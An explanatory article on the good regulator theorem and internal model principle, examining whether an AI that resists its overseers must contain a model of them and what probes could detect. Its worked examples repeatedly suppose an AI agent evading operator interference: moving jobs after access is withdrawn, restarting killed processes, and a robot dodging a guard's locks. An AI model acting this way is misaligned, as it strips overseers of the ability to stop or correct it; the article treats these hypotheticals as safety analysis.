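# The good regulator theorem and whether an AI must model its overseers to resist them

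## The question, and what it means to have a model of an overseer

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that whatever controls a system well has to be a model of it. Their examples were airports and the brain. Writers on AI safety later took up the theorem because it seems relevant to AI systems that people try to stop.

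Suppose an AI agent is running a long computing job. An operator withdraws its access to a server, and the agent moves the work to another one. The operator ends one of its processes, and the agent starts a new one and finishes the job. Must the agent contain a representation of the operator to do this? The operator is an *overseer*, meaning a person, team or automated monitor that can stop, correct or restrict an AI system. Each attempt to change or end what the agent is doing is *interference*. If the good regulator theorem, published in 1970, held in the ordinary sense of the word "model", the agent would need a representation of the operator, since the operator is part of the system whose outcome the agent controls.

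### Regulators, disturbances and outcomes

A *regulator* is a system whose actions keep some *outcome* steady, or within a target range, despite disturbances. The usual example is a household thermostat, where the outcome is the temperature of the room. A *disturbance* is anything outside the regulator that would push the outcome away from its target, such as a cold night or a person opening a window. The thermostat responds to both in the same way, by switching on the heater when the room cools. Human intervention can therefore count as a disturbance, which is why a theorem about regulators is relevant to overseers.

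The comparison is limited because cold air does not change course when the heater comes on, whereas a person who wants the room cold may notice the heater and open a second window. Conant and Ashby call the rest of the system the regulator's "opponent", and one of their examples is a hunter firing at a pheasant, where the disturbances include the angle of the bird's flight and the direction of the wind. But in their mathematics the opponent is a set of events with given frequencies, and their example does not describe the pheasant adjusting to the hunter.

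A *policy* is the rule that gives an agent's action for each situation or history. The thermostat's policy may be just "heater on below 19 °C, off above 21 °C". An AI agent's policy has the same form on a larger scale. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a map from the history so far, together with a goal, to the next action.

There is more than one way to define success. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, mark out a "good set" of acceptable states, so that a thermostat might succeed by keeping the room between 19 and 25 °C. Conant and Ashby use *entropy*, a measure in bits of how spread out a probability distribution is. For an outcome Z whose possible values z have probabilities p(z), it is

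H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

The entropy of a room's temperature readings is 0 if every reading is 20 °C, and 2 bits if the readings are equally often 18, 19, 20 and 21 °C. A good regulator in the 1970 sense makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as small as possible. This criterion favors predictable outcomes, whether or not anyone wants them. Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats an example from an earlier primer by Daniel Scholten, in which a thermostat that almost always holds a room at 350 °F has an outcome entropy near zero but is useless. Similarly, the entropy is zero if an overseer stops an agent's job every time, so a claim about resistance has to specify the target outcome as well as the spread of outcomes.

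### Why the answer matters

If an AI must represent its overseers to resist them, inspecting its internals could reveal that representation before it resists anyone, and a thorough search that found none would be reassuring. But if resistance can arise without such a representation, finding none would be only weak evidence of safety.

Researchers already do such inspection by training a *probe*, a simple and usually linear function that predicts some fact about the world from a neural network's activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to an output). *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria for when a successful probe has found a model. The probe must be simple, because a complicated one could be computing the fact itself. If an equally simple function can recover the same fact from the raw input,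 the network has not learned it. Experimenters can also test whether the network uses the representation by altering it and checking whether the output changes.

Li and colleagues give an example close to what one would look for in an AI that models its overseer. Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. Li and colleagues describe this neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind, but note that another paper has questioned its role in the network's predictions.

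The condition about raw input would be hard to meet when the thing being modeled is an overseer. If a language model's prompt states that a supervisor is watching, a probe that recovers "supervisor watching" from the activations may only be detecting that statement. Even a sound positive result wouldn't show what the representation is for, since a system may represent its overseer in order to follow instructions well.

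### Five senses of "model"

How much an inspector could find depends on what counts as a model. Conant and Ashby go from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights to a subway map on which only the connections are right, and find no natural boundary between model and non-model. They remark that it might seem possible to make "practically any assertion one likes" true by adjusting the definitions, though they believed they could identify one case worth stating. Later work has added other senses of "model", and at least five are now in use.

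The weakest definition of a model, from 1970, requires only that the regulator's *actions are a function of the system's state*, so anyone who knows the state knows the action. A heater that stays on in all weather meets this definition, because a constant is a function. Harwood refuses to call such a regulator a model because its action is constant, as do Richens and colleagues.

A second sense requires *stored information about the state*. *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) distinguishes a regulator that behaves as if it had first worked out the state from one that does work it out, keeps the result and acts on it later. Li and colleagues' criteria also fit this sense. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose activations encode its position on a floor plan.

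Control theorists use "model" more specifically to mean a *copy of the dynamics*, a part of the controller that evolves by the same law as whatever generates the disturbance. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, gives the example of an oscillator inside a controller that must cancel a disturbance of fixed frequency. The theory assumes that the generator runs on its own, without input from the controller. This assumption fits the weather better than it fits an overseer, who watches the controller and can react to it.

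Richens and colleagues treat a world model as information, recoverable from an agent's behaviour, that can be used to predict the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. They extract it by posing many goals to the agent and computing the predictions from its choices. This shows that the policy encodes the information, but leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan.

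Virgo and colleagues work with *beliefs attributed by an observer*. The observer assigns to each internal state of the regulator a set of states that the world might be in. These "beliefs" must change as a consistent reasoner's would, given the same actions and sensor readings. The assignment depends on the observer as well as the system, and it can be trivial. An observer can assign a doorstop a single belief that never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects clue by clue also meets the requirement, but with much richer beliefs.

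A device can have a model in one sense but not in another. Ruffini gives the example of an on/off home thermostat that lets the temperature swing within a band. It has no integrator, a component that accumulates past error, so it lacks the copy of the dynamics needed to hold the temperature exactly at a constant setting. But its switching rule reflects the facts that heating raises the temperature and that the room responds slowly. The thermostat therefore has a model by Ruffini's looser standard, under which a regulator contains a model if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest possible description of the world.

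The senses differ in what an inspector would need to examine. Searching a system's internals could in principle confirm or refute that it contains stored information or a copy of the dynamics. The 1970 sense concerns only behaviour. The predictor of Richens and colleagues can be computed by querying the policy, even when the developer keeps the network's weights private. To attribute beliefs, an inspector must know how the internal states change, but won't find a separate component that is the model.

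### Four grades of representing an overseer

These senses all concern what it takes to have a model, but they leave open what the model is of. A system that people interfere with could hold information about the interference without holding any about the people. The literature has no standard scale for comparing cases on this point, so this reference uses its own four grades, listed below.

For example, a delivery robot might carry parcels from a loading bay to an office. The route through the main door takes 4 minutes, and the route through the back corridor takes 6. A guard sometimes locks the main door, and the robot takes 2 minutes to reach it. The robot is the regulator, delivery on time is the outcome, the guard is the overseer, and locking the door is the interference.

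The first grade is *response to effects*, in which the system reacts to how interference changes the outcome but stores nothing about the source of the interference. The robot reaches the door, fails to open it, turns back and goes round, taking 10 minutes in total. It would do the same if a jammed hinge or a stack of boxes blocked the door. Conant and Ashby describe such a reflex in the cow, where a centre in the brain raises heat production once the blood has cooled, whatever cooled it.

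The second grade is a *model of the disturbance*, in which the system has stored information about the size or time pattern of the interference, whoever causes it. The robot's log shows that the door is locked after six in the evening, so from then on the robot goes straight to the back corridor and arrives in 6 minutes. The log would look the same whether a person or a timer worked the lock.

Suppose the guard now watches a camera over the front gate of the loading bay, and also locks the back corridor when he sees the robot set off. A log of hours no longer helps, because the locking depends on what the robot does. The third grade is a *model of the overseer's behaviour*, which is information about when and how the overseer will act, given the situation and what the system does. In this case, the information is that leaving by the front gate leads to locked doors, while leaving by a side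 hatch, which makes the trip a minute longer, does not. A world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues has this form, since it gives a next state for each action. If the guard is part of the robot's environment, an accurate world model has to cover what he does. It need not cover why he does it, since the same information would fit an automatic lock wired to the camera.

A *model of the overseer's mind*, the fourth grade, represents the overseer as an agent with beliefs and aims. The robot would represent the guard as someone who wants to keep parcels out of the office after hours, and who believes that the robot is still on its charger because he saw it there at six. This model improves on the third grade in situations without precedent. Suppose a new guard takes over, and the building manager has told him that evening deliveries are allowed. A record of the old guard's habits wouldn't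 help the robot predict what the new guard will do, but the robot could infer from what he wants and believes that he will probably leave the door open. The robot could use the same model to deceive a guard or to ask his permission.

The grade the robot needs depends on the building and the deadline as much as on the guard. If the guard locks only the main door and the robot has 12 minutes to deliver, a robot that only responds to effects is on time every evening. If the limit is 8 minutes, that robot is late whenever it meets a locked door. If this happens on a quarter of its runs, the outcome "on time or late" has an entropy of about 0.81 bits. A robot that knows the hours when the door is locked reduces this to 0.

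We also can't tell the grade from the robot's success. Suppose the designer, for his own reasons, had the robot leave by the side hatch on every run. It would get past the guard at the camera each time, in 7 minutes, without containing any information about him. Like the heater that never switches off, it would do the same thing every time. If the sensors registered one evening that the guard's desk was empty, a robot with a model of his behaviour could take the 4-minute route, while this one would still use the hatch.

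## What Conant and Ashby proved in 1970

Conant and Ashby proved that, among the regulators that make an outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest ones use a fixed rule to choose an action based on the system's state. This result is much narrower than the paper's title. Whether such a rule amounts to a model of an overseer depends on what inputs the rule requires and how much detail it can leave out.

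### The setup

The scheme comes from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950). Disturbances D act on a system S, and a regulator R receives information about them. At an airport, D includes snow and mechanical emergencies, S includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, and R is what happens in the control tower. The system and the regulator together determine an outcome in a set Z, which covers everything that may happen at the airport, good or bad. Three functions connect these sets:

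φ: D → S, ρ: D → R, ψ: R × S → Z.

For each disturbance, φ gives the system's state and ρ gives the regulator's action. For each pair of action and state, ψ gives the outcome. One can write ψ as a table with actions as rows, states as columns and outcomes in the cells, like the payoff table of a game. This fits Conant and Ashby's name for S, the regulator's "opponent".

Conant and Ashby first define success as keeping the outcome inside a subset G of good outcomes, which they write as ρ ⊂ [ψ⁻¹(G)]φ. In a 2016 blog post, *The Internal Model Principle*, the mathematician John Baez said he got stuck on the paper's notation, so he gave his own guess at the core of the theorem instead. *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016), a reply to Baez, explains the formula using the game table. On this reading, a good regulator may take any action whose row has an outcome in G in the column for the current state.

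Conant and Ashby then consider two other measures of success, the root-mean-square size of the outcome and its entropy H(Z). They choose entropy because it also works for outcomes that can be classified but not measured, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. From then on, a regulator is optimal if no other achieves a lower H(Z), and G plays no part in the theorem.

### Acting on the error or on its cause

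A cow's brain has a reflex that warms the animal once its blood has cooled. This reflex is *error-controlled*, meaning that it acts on a deviation that has already happened. It is only a reserve for a *cause-controlled* mechanism, which responds to cold at the skin before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby describe putting a sensitive temperature recorder in the cow's brain and driving ice-cold air past the animal. The temperature rises without falling first, because the nervous system has sensed the cold at the skin and the body has already begun to produce heat.

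Conant and Ashby consider error control inferior to cause control. Conant had argued in 1969 that error control lets information about the disturbance through to the outcome, so some variation has to remain and H(Z) can't reach zero. Under cause control, H(Z) can reach zero, at least in principle. The rest of the 1970 paper is mainly about cause control, though Conant and Ashby add that the theorem applies to both.

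An AI agent could resist interference in either way. If it finds that its job has stopped and restarts it, it acts on the error. If it reads a notice that its access will end tonight and moves the job this afternoon, it acts on the cause. The notice gives the agent earlier information about the operator, but the agent need not store anything about when operators send notices, just as the nerves in a cow's skin hold no forecast of the weather. Acting on the notice is slightly above the first grade, response to effects, because the agent reacts to a sign of the interference before the effect arrives. It is below the second grade because the agent keeps no record.

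### The theorem and its proof

Let p(S) be the frequencies of the system's states, fixed in advance. A regulator is a set of conditional probabilities p(R|S), which give the chance of each action in each state. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator, meaning one without needless randomness, follows a mapping h: S → R that assigns exactly one action to each state.

The proof uses one fact about entropy. Suppose outcome a is at least as likely as outcome b, and shift a small probability δ from b to a while leaving all other outcomes alone. The entropy then changes at the rate

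dH/dδ = −log₂[(p(a) + δ) / (p(b) − δ)].

This is negative because the fraction is greater than 1, so making two probabilities more unequal lowers the entropy. With only two outcomes, the graph of entropy against the probability of one of them is concave, an arch that peaks at 1 bit for an even split and falls to 0 at both ends.

Conant and Ashby next prove the lemma that, in any given state, an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes. Suppose that in state s it sometimes takes r1, which leads to a, and sometimes r2, which leads to b. One of these outcomes, say a, is at least as likely as the other across all states. If the regulator took r1 slightly more often in s, and r2 slightly less often, probability would shift from b to a and H(Z) would fall. This contradicts the assumption that H(Z) was already as low as possible.

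An optimal regulator may still choose randomly between r1 and r2 in a state where both lead to outcome a. If it always takes one of them instead, the outcomes don't change. Repeating this for every state leaves only probabilities of 0 and 1, which define a mapping h from states to actions, and this completes the proof.

The lemma shows that under every optimal regulator, the system's state determines the outcome. The state also determines the regulator's action, but only if the regulator doesn't choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome.

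### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent has to finish a job on one of two servers, and an operator interferes before each run. In half the runs, she closes server 2 (state s1). In a quarter, she closes server 1 (s2), and in the remaining quarter, she closes server 2 and slows the network (s3). The agent sees what she has done and then uses server 1 (action r1) or server 2 (action r2). The outcome is a if the job finishes and b if it fails.

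| | s1 (probability 1/2) | s2 (1/4) | s3 (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1: use server 1 | a | b | a |
| r2: use server 2 | b | a | b |

An agent that takes r1, r2 and r1 in the three states finishes every job, and H(Z) = 0. An agent that always takes r1 finishes three jobs in four, which gives

H(Z) = −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81 bits.

Suppose another agent chooses correctly in s1 and s2 but tosses a coin to choose between r1 and r2 in s3. It finishes seven jobs in eight, and its outcome has an entropy of about 0.54 bits. By the lemma, this agent can't be optimal, since r1 and r2 lead to different outcomes in s3. If it always takes r1 there, the entropy falls to 0.

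The mapping r1, r2, r1 discards some information about the state. Someone who saw only the agent's choice could tell whether server 1 was open, but not whether the network was slow. The state has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and the action carries 0.81 bits of that.

Suppose the operator loses the power to close server 1, so that r1 leads to a in every column, while r2 still gives b, a, b. Always taking r1 is now optimal because its outcome entropy is 0, and the agent still counts as a "model" of the system that the operator controls. But its action carries 0 bits of information about what she did, and it would do just as well if it could not see her moves. The earlier mapping r1, r2, r1 is also still optimal, and both mappings are deterministic, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

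### How little "model" means here

Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, raises the constant-action objection with a golf putter. In his example, the ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator. It counts as a model of the hole, for the same reason as the heater that stays on in all weather, even though its angle carries no information about where the hole is.

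The objection succeeds, and the paper's vocabulary makes the problem easy to miss. In their abstract, Conant and Ashby claim that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system. An isomorphism normally works in both directions, so one could recover the state from the action. Their actual condition is that some h exists with

ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every input i,

where ρ and σ give the responses of the regulator and the system to an input they share. This works in one direction only. It lets someone who knows the system's response calculate the regulator's, but the regulator need not use the system's response to produce its own. A constant ρ satisfies the condition for any system whatever.

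Many who cite the theorem assume the stronger reading. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, accepts it as proof that regulation requires an internal model, and counts a thermostat as containing a model of the room's temperature. Thobani's examples include Seligman, Railton, Baumeister and Sripada (2013), who took the theorem to prove that the brain needs internal models, meaning representations that can simulate possible futures. He also cites Atkeson (2020), who advised new robotics students that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

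Frith and Metzinger have applied the theorem to something close to an overseer. They argue that an agent trying to avoid punishment by society is trying to regulate society's behaviour, and so has to internalise a model of society's preferences. That would be a model of the fourth grade, a model of the overseer's mind. Their conclusion may well be true of people, but the theorem hardly supports it, because the theorem implies at most that the agent's conduct is a function of what society does.

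One way to exclude the putter is to compare a regulator with doing nothing. Ruffini counts a regulator as good only if the system's output has a shorter minimal description with the regulator on than with a null regulator, whose own output is always zero. The putter fails this test because the ball goes in anyway. But some constant actions would still pass, so a regulator can be useful and carry no information about what it counters. For example, a pump that never stops might keep a tank full to the overflow, where the level would otherwise vary with the rain.

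### Full knowledge of the state

In the proof, the regulator's probabilities are conditional on S itself. Wentworth pointed out that this replaces the paper's original problem, in which the regulator responds to an input and might have to work out the state from it. A regulator that already has the state could meet the definition by copying S to its output, as long as doing so was optimal.

Suppose that in the original server example, the agent can detect only whether the network is slow. It can recognise s3, but it can't tell s1 from s2. Its best policy is to use server 1 every time, which finishes three jobs in four, so the agent gains nothing from its working sensor. Even under this policy, the outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits.

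This gap in the theorem can be repaired. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives a version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of the state, keeping the requirements of minimal entropy and no needless randomness. Such a version can work because each outcome's probability is a weighted average over the regulator's choices and entropy is concave, so randomising can't beat the best deterministic rule. But that rule maps what the regulator *observes* to what it does, so it can depend on the operator only to the extent that the observations reveal something about her.

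### Only the simplest of the best

The title refers to every good regulator, but Virgo and colleagues note that the theorem establishes only that some good regulators are models, namely those that are not "unnecessarily complex". Conant and Ashby concede this in their comments after the proof. They consider it a minor qualification, on the grounds that any optimal regulator that isn't a model is more complex than it needs to be.

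Thobani questions whether removing randomness makes a regulator simpler in any practical sense. A device whose states follow the system without noise could take more work to build than a noisy one. In the second server example, an agent that picks a server at random in s2 finishes every job. An engineer might have no reason to remove the coin toss, and the theorem doesn't apply to the agent until it is removed.

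The restriction to optimal regulators seems more serious for AI. The agent that tossed a coin in s3 finished seven jobs in eight. An operator would regard that as effective resistance, but the theorem implies nothing about how the agent did it. No result in the paper covers nearly optimal regulators. Li and colleagues doubt that the theorem is useful for neural networks at all, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Few trained networks would be exactly optimal against every move an overseer could make.

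### Predictable outcomes and good ones

In the original server example, the mapping r2, r1, r2 makes the agent always pick the closed server, so every job fails. The mapping is still optimal because the entropy is 0, as with the thermostat that holds a room at 350 °F.

A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the more vivid example of a town whose streets tend to fill with garbage. Suppose crews can clear the streets on calm days but not on windy ones, and one day in ten is windy. If the crews go out every day, the streets are clean 90% of the time and the entropy of the outcome is 0.47 bits. If nobody goes out, the streets are full of garbage every day and the entropy is 0. The optimal regulator, which is the one that minimizes entropy, therefore does nothing, and it still qualifies as a model of the weather.

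One defence is that a "good regulator" means one that keeps outcomes regular. A reviewer of Thobani's paper suggested that Conant and Ashby may have seen keeping the outcome within a narrow range as the hard part, and the location of that range as a matter of choice. This is a fair reading of the mathematics, but it weakens the title, since most readers will take "good" to mean good at achieving some purpose.

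Wentworth replied to the commenter with a construction that builds a purpose into the outcome. The idea is to attach coin tosses to unwanted outcomes and count the results as part of the outcome, so that a bad day brings extra entropy. If one toss goes with each day of garbage-filled streets, doing nothing has an entropy of 1 bit. Clearing the streets has 0.47 + 0.1 = 0.57 bits, so clearing is now better. More generally, let U(z) be a utility, a number for how desirable the outcome z is, scaled so that it is never positive. Attach −U(z) bits of random tosses to each z, using a biased coin for any fraction of a bit, and call the enlarged outcome Z′. Then

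H(Z′) = H(Z) + E[−U(Z)],

where E stands for the average over outcomes. Minimising the last term is the same as maximising expected utility.

Another commenter noticed that the term H(Z) can make the regulator choose the worse policy. If the crews succeed only half the time, clearing the garbage has an entropy of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits against 1 bit for doing nothing, so the regulator again leaves it where it is. The commenter corrects this by adjusting the number of tosses to each outcome's probability so that H(Z) cancels out. This is exact but awkward, because the probability depends on what the regulator does. Adding tosses is a cruder solution. With three for each bad day, clearing the garbage has 2.5 bits and doing nothing has 3, so the regulator clears it. H(Z) can never exceed the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so with enough tosses the difference in expected utility between any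 two policies will outweigh it.

The 1970 proof doesn't cover these enlarged outcomes, because it assumes that R and S completely determine Z, and with the tosses they don't. If the number of tosses for each outcome is fixed, the concavity argument still shows that some deterministic rule is optimal. So the entropy criterion can represent a purpose, but only after someone has chosen the purpose and written it into Z.

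### A single move

The theorem doesn't explicitly represent time. A state occurs, the regulator acts and an outcome follows, but the outcome doesn't affect the next state. Conant and Ashby allow the variables to include earlier events, so the theorem can cover a regulator with memory if one defines the sets suitably. They also allow p(S) to drift slowly. The mapping h then drifts too, and the regulator becomes what they call a time-varying model.

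A household thermostat fits this scheme if S is the room's present temperature and Z is its temperature a minute later. But the theorem treats each minute as a new draw from p(S), whereas the heat added in one minute changes the temperature at the start of the next. The theorem also leaves out delay, which is why the cow's brain reflex is inferior to its skin reflex. Control theorists later used the internal model principle, which rests on different assumptions, to deal with systems that run over time.

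A fixed p(S) is a worse approximation for an operator than for a room. Once she notices that the agent switches servers whenever she closes one, she may close both, or wait until the agent has chosen and then close the server it is using. How often she makes each move then depends on what the agent does, which the proof doesn't allow for. If she always moves last, the job fails under every mapping in the table.

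### What follows about an interferer

Suppose that S is the operator's move and that the agent sees each move before it acts. If the agent makes the outcome as predictable as any agent could, and does so without needless randomness, the theorem implies only that its response is a function of her move. In the original server example, a script with the single rule "if server 1 is closed, use server 2, otherwise use server 1" meets this condition. The script contains nothing about the operator, and it would work equally well if a power cut had closed the server. When a constant action is optimal, as in the altered example, the response need not depend on her move at all.

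The proof uses p(S), the frequency of each of the operator's moves, and the best mapping sometimes depends on these frequencies. Suppose that one move lets the agent bring about either a or b, while a second always leads to a and a third always leads to b. To minimise the entropy, the agent should respond to the first move with a if the second move is more common than the third, and with b if it is less common. The frequencies matter here because the entropy criterion accepts any outcome that is common enough. If the agent's target is instead fixed as a, and it sees the operator's move, it can take an action that leads to a whenever there is one, regardless of how often she makes that move.

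The frequencies matter again when the agent can't see the operator's move. With only the network sensor, it should use server 1 because the operator closes server 2 more often. A designer would need to know this habit, or a training process would have to pick it up from experience. The finished agent could still consist of one instruction to use server 1.

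## Feedback controllers and the internal model principle

The 1970 theorem treats regulation as a single move. The internal model principle, from control theory, applies to regulators that run over time, which control theorists call controllers. It implies that, under certain assumptions, a controller can perfectly cancel a whole class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the dynamics that generate them. Many useful controllers cancel disturbances imperfectly and contain no such copy.

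### Controllers that store nothing

A household thermostat keeps no record of cold nights or open windows. Its switching rule reflects the thermostat's effect on the room but contains no information about where the cold comes from.

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg imagined even simpler devices in his book *Vehicles* (1984). One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, and each sensor drives the motor on its own side. When a lamp shines from the left, the left motor runs faster and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. With the wires crossed, it turns towards the lamp. Braitenberg called the first behaviour "fear" and the second "aggression", and he thought people who see a mechanism only from outside tend to overestimate its complexity. A vehicle of the first kind would avoid a night guard with a torch in the same way that it would avoid a street lamp.

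Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued around 1990 that the world is its own best model. His robots continually sensed their surroundings instead of planning from a stored map, which may be out of date. But such a robot can respond only to what it senses now, like the delivery robot that discovered the locked door by reaching it.

Perceptual control theory, which the engineer William Powers developed from the 1960s on, extends the case against models to people and animals. On this theory, an organism acts to keep what it perceives close to a reference value. A driver in a crosswind steers to keep the car in its lane, without measuring or predicting the wind. A fielder can catch a ball without calculating its path. She can run so that the ball stays in the same direction from her, because a ball that gets closer without changing direction is on course to meet her.

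The thermostat example shows only that control doesn't always require a model. Models may still be useful, and how well a controller can perform without one is a separate question.

### A stored sum

Consider an AI agent with a long computing job. Let x(t) be the number of hours by which the job is behind schedule at step t, with negative values when it is ahead. At each step the agent makes a correction u(t), which is negative when it puts in extra work. An operator has restricted its servers, which adds a delay d at every step, so

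x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d.

The agent doesn't know that d is 1. Its first policy is to make up half of the current delay at each step, u = −0.5x. If the job starts on schedule, the delay is 1 hour after the first step, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it approaches 2. At 2 hours the agent makes up exactly the one hour that the operator adds, so the delay stays there. This policy limits the delay but can't remove it, because the agent does extra work only while the job is late.

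A stronger reaction reduces the delay only up to a point. If the agent makes up a fraction k of the delay, the delay settles at d/k, which is 1 hour for k = 1. Above that the agent overshoots, and from k = 2 upward the state no longer settles. The remaining delay therefore always exceeds half an hour.

Now give the agent one number of memory, m, which starts at 0:

u(t) = −0.5x(t) − m(t),
m(t+1) = m(t) + 0.1x(t).

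The delay rises to 1.65 hours at the third step, falls to about 0.23 hours by the tenth, and settles at 0 after a small overshoot. m settles at 1, where it exactly cancels the operator's delay. In this method, which engineers call *integral control*, m is a tenth of the sum of all past delays, so it can't settle until x is 0.

The stored number is information about the size of the push. If the operator lifts the restriction once m has reached 1, the agent still does the extra hour of work at the next step and gets ahead of schedule, until m drifts back to 0. In *A Bayesian perspective on classical control*, Baltieri traces the link between integral control and the estimation of a bias to work by Johnson in the 1960s and 1970s.

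But m contains nothing about the source. A failing disk that delayed the agent by an hour at every step would also bring m to 1. On the four-grade scale, the first policy only responds to effects, while the second models the disturbance with one number.

Strictly, m records the correction needed to offset the push, which need not equal the push. If each hour of extra work recovers only 0.8 hours of delay, m settles at 1.25 and the delay still vanishes. An agent with no memory, whose designer knew that d = 1 and wrote u = −0.5x − 1, also removes the delay as long as conditions are as the designer expected. If extra work is only 80% effective, this agent ends up half an hour late, and if the operator raises d to 3 while the work stays fully effective, it ends up 4 hours late.

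### A push that varies

The stored sum works for every constant push, but not for one that keeps changing. Suppose the operator restricts the servers at some steps and lends the agent extra ones at others, so that d repeats the sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, which samples a sine wave with a period of six steps. Under the policy without memory, the job swings between 1.33 hours late and 1.33 hours early. With the stored sum, the swing grows slightly, to about 1.48 hours either way, because m always lags behind the changing push.

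A sampled sine wave follows the rule

d(t+1) = 2cos(ω) d(t) − d(t−1),

where ω is the angle the wave advances at each step. For a period of six steps, ω is 60° and 2cos(ω) is 1, so each value is the last one minus the one before it. The agent can use the same rule in its memory:

u(t) = −0.5x(t) − p(t),
p(t+1) = p(t) − p(t−1) − 0.3x(t).

Without the last term, p would be a free-running oscillator with a period of six steps. The last term adjusts p's height and timing to match the operator's wave. It has a minus sign because the delay at step t reflects earlier pushes, and by step t+1 the wave has usually begun to reverse. If p starts at 0, after twenty steps the job stays within 0.03 hours of its schedule.

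An agent that can observe only x needs some such oscillator. To keep x at 0, the agent must apply a correction of −d at every step. But while x stays at 0, the agent gets no information about the push, so it has to continue the wave from memory. That memory must follow the rule shared by all waves of this period, because a recording of one wave would fail if the operator started at a different step or imposed larger restrictions.

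The oscillator's period must also match that of the push. If the operator switches to a sine wave with a period of eight steps, the oscillator above leaves x swinging with about 1.14 times the amplitude of the push.

### The linear version

*The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976) sets out the general result. The controlled system is linear, with constant coefficients and finitely many state variables. An *exosystem*, which is linear and has no randomness, generates the disturbances and any signals that the outcome should follow. The system together with its controller must be stable, and the error must still go to zero after small changes in certain parameters, such as the effectiveness of the agent's extra work.

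Under these assumptions, the controller must use feedback from the outcome it regulates, and the feedback path must contain a copy of the exosystem's dynamics. A controller that regulates several outcomes may need several copies. For constant pushes, the exosystem's rule is d(t+1) = d(t), and the copy is the stored sum, which stays constant when x = 0. For the six-step wave, the copy is the oscillator.

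Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen trace the principle to Davison as well as to Francis and Wonham, and state it as an equivalence. They show that a robust controller divides into a part that contains the internal model and a part that stabilises the whole, even for systems with infinitely many state variables. In the agent's policy, m or p is the model and the term −0.5x stabilises the schedule.

The requirement that regulation survive small changes rules out some ways of avoiding a copy. An agent that could see d directly might set u = −0.5x − d and need no memory. This works if extra work is fully effective, but at 80% effectiveness a constant push of 1 leaves the job half an hour late. Like the cow's skin reflex, this policy responds to the cause, and it depends on a correct estimate of how much action is needed to offset it.

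In a later account of the principle, Wonham (2018) describes how control theorists generalized from the constant signals of ordinary industrial controllers to signals produced by any linear generator. He regards robustness as largely a matter of technology and concentrates on whether good regulation requires error feedback and an internal model. He argues that if it does, the requirement should hold for a very wide class of systems, including nonlinear ones.

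### The abstract version

Wonham's general version drops the linear equations and uses only sets and functions. Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* presents it without most of the original algebra. Let X be the set of joint states of the controller and its environment, and let α: X → X give the next joint state. Let γ: X → C pick out the controller's part of each joint state, and let K be the set of good joint states.

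The *regulation* condition is that K contains a set E that the system never leaves, so α(E) ⊂ E. The *feedback* condition is that within K the controller's next state depends only on its current state, so if x and y are in K and γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)). The *observability* condition, which Harwood calls detectability, is that any two different states x and y in E eventually lead to different controller states. Someone who knew α and γ and watched the controller for long enough could therefore work out where in E the whole system had started.

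The theorem has two conclusions. There is exactly one map β: C → C such that

β(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K,

and γ is one-to-one on E. The first gives the controller a law of motion of its own that agrees with the motion of the whole. The second means that, as long as the system stays in E, the controller's state determines the joint state, and so the environment's state too.

The proof defines β(c) as the controller part of α(x), where x is any state in K whose controller part is c. At least one such x exists because C includes only the controller states that occur within K, and by the feedback condition every choice of x gives the same result. To show that γ is one-to-one, suppose that two different states in E had the same controller part. By the feedback condition, all their later controller parts would also be the same, which contradicts observability.

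The agent with the oscillator satisfies all three conditions once its errors have died out. The good states are those with x = 0. With no error, the next value of p depends only on the last two, and those two values determine the operator's next push.

The name of the feedback condition is confusing, since a controller that runs by itself does not respond to its environment. Harwood explains the name with the standard diagram of a regulator, in which only the error drives the controller. In a good state the error is zero, so the controller receives no signal from outside and runs by itself.

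He also suggests reading observability as a rule for how to label states. If the difference between two states of the environment never affects what the controller does, they can be treated as one state when applying the theorem. For example, two operators might restrict the servers on the same timetable, one to save money and the other because she distrusts the agent. If the agent's memory runs the same way in both cases, the two operators count as one state. A model in this sense therefore need not contain anything about why someone interferes.

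### Whether the assumptions contain the conclusion

A commenter on Harwood's post objected that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. Observability matches each joint state with a sequence of controller states. The feedback condition matches each such sequence with its first member. Together, the two conditions match joint states with controller states, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

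Harwood replied that this sounded about right. As he understands Wonham, Wonham also claims that the assumptions hold naturally when a real controller is doing its job. If so, the theorem is informative about real systems even though the proof is easy. Harwood doesn't defend that claim. On whether the theorem's models correspond to agents' world models, his answer is somewhere between "sort of" and "no".

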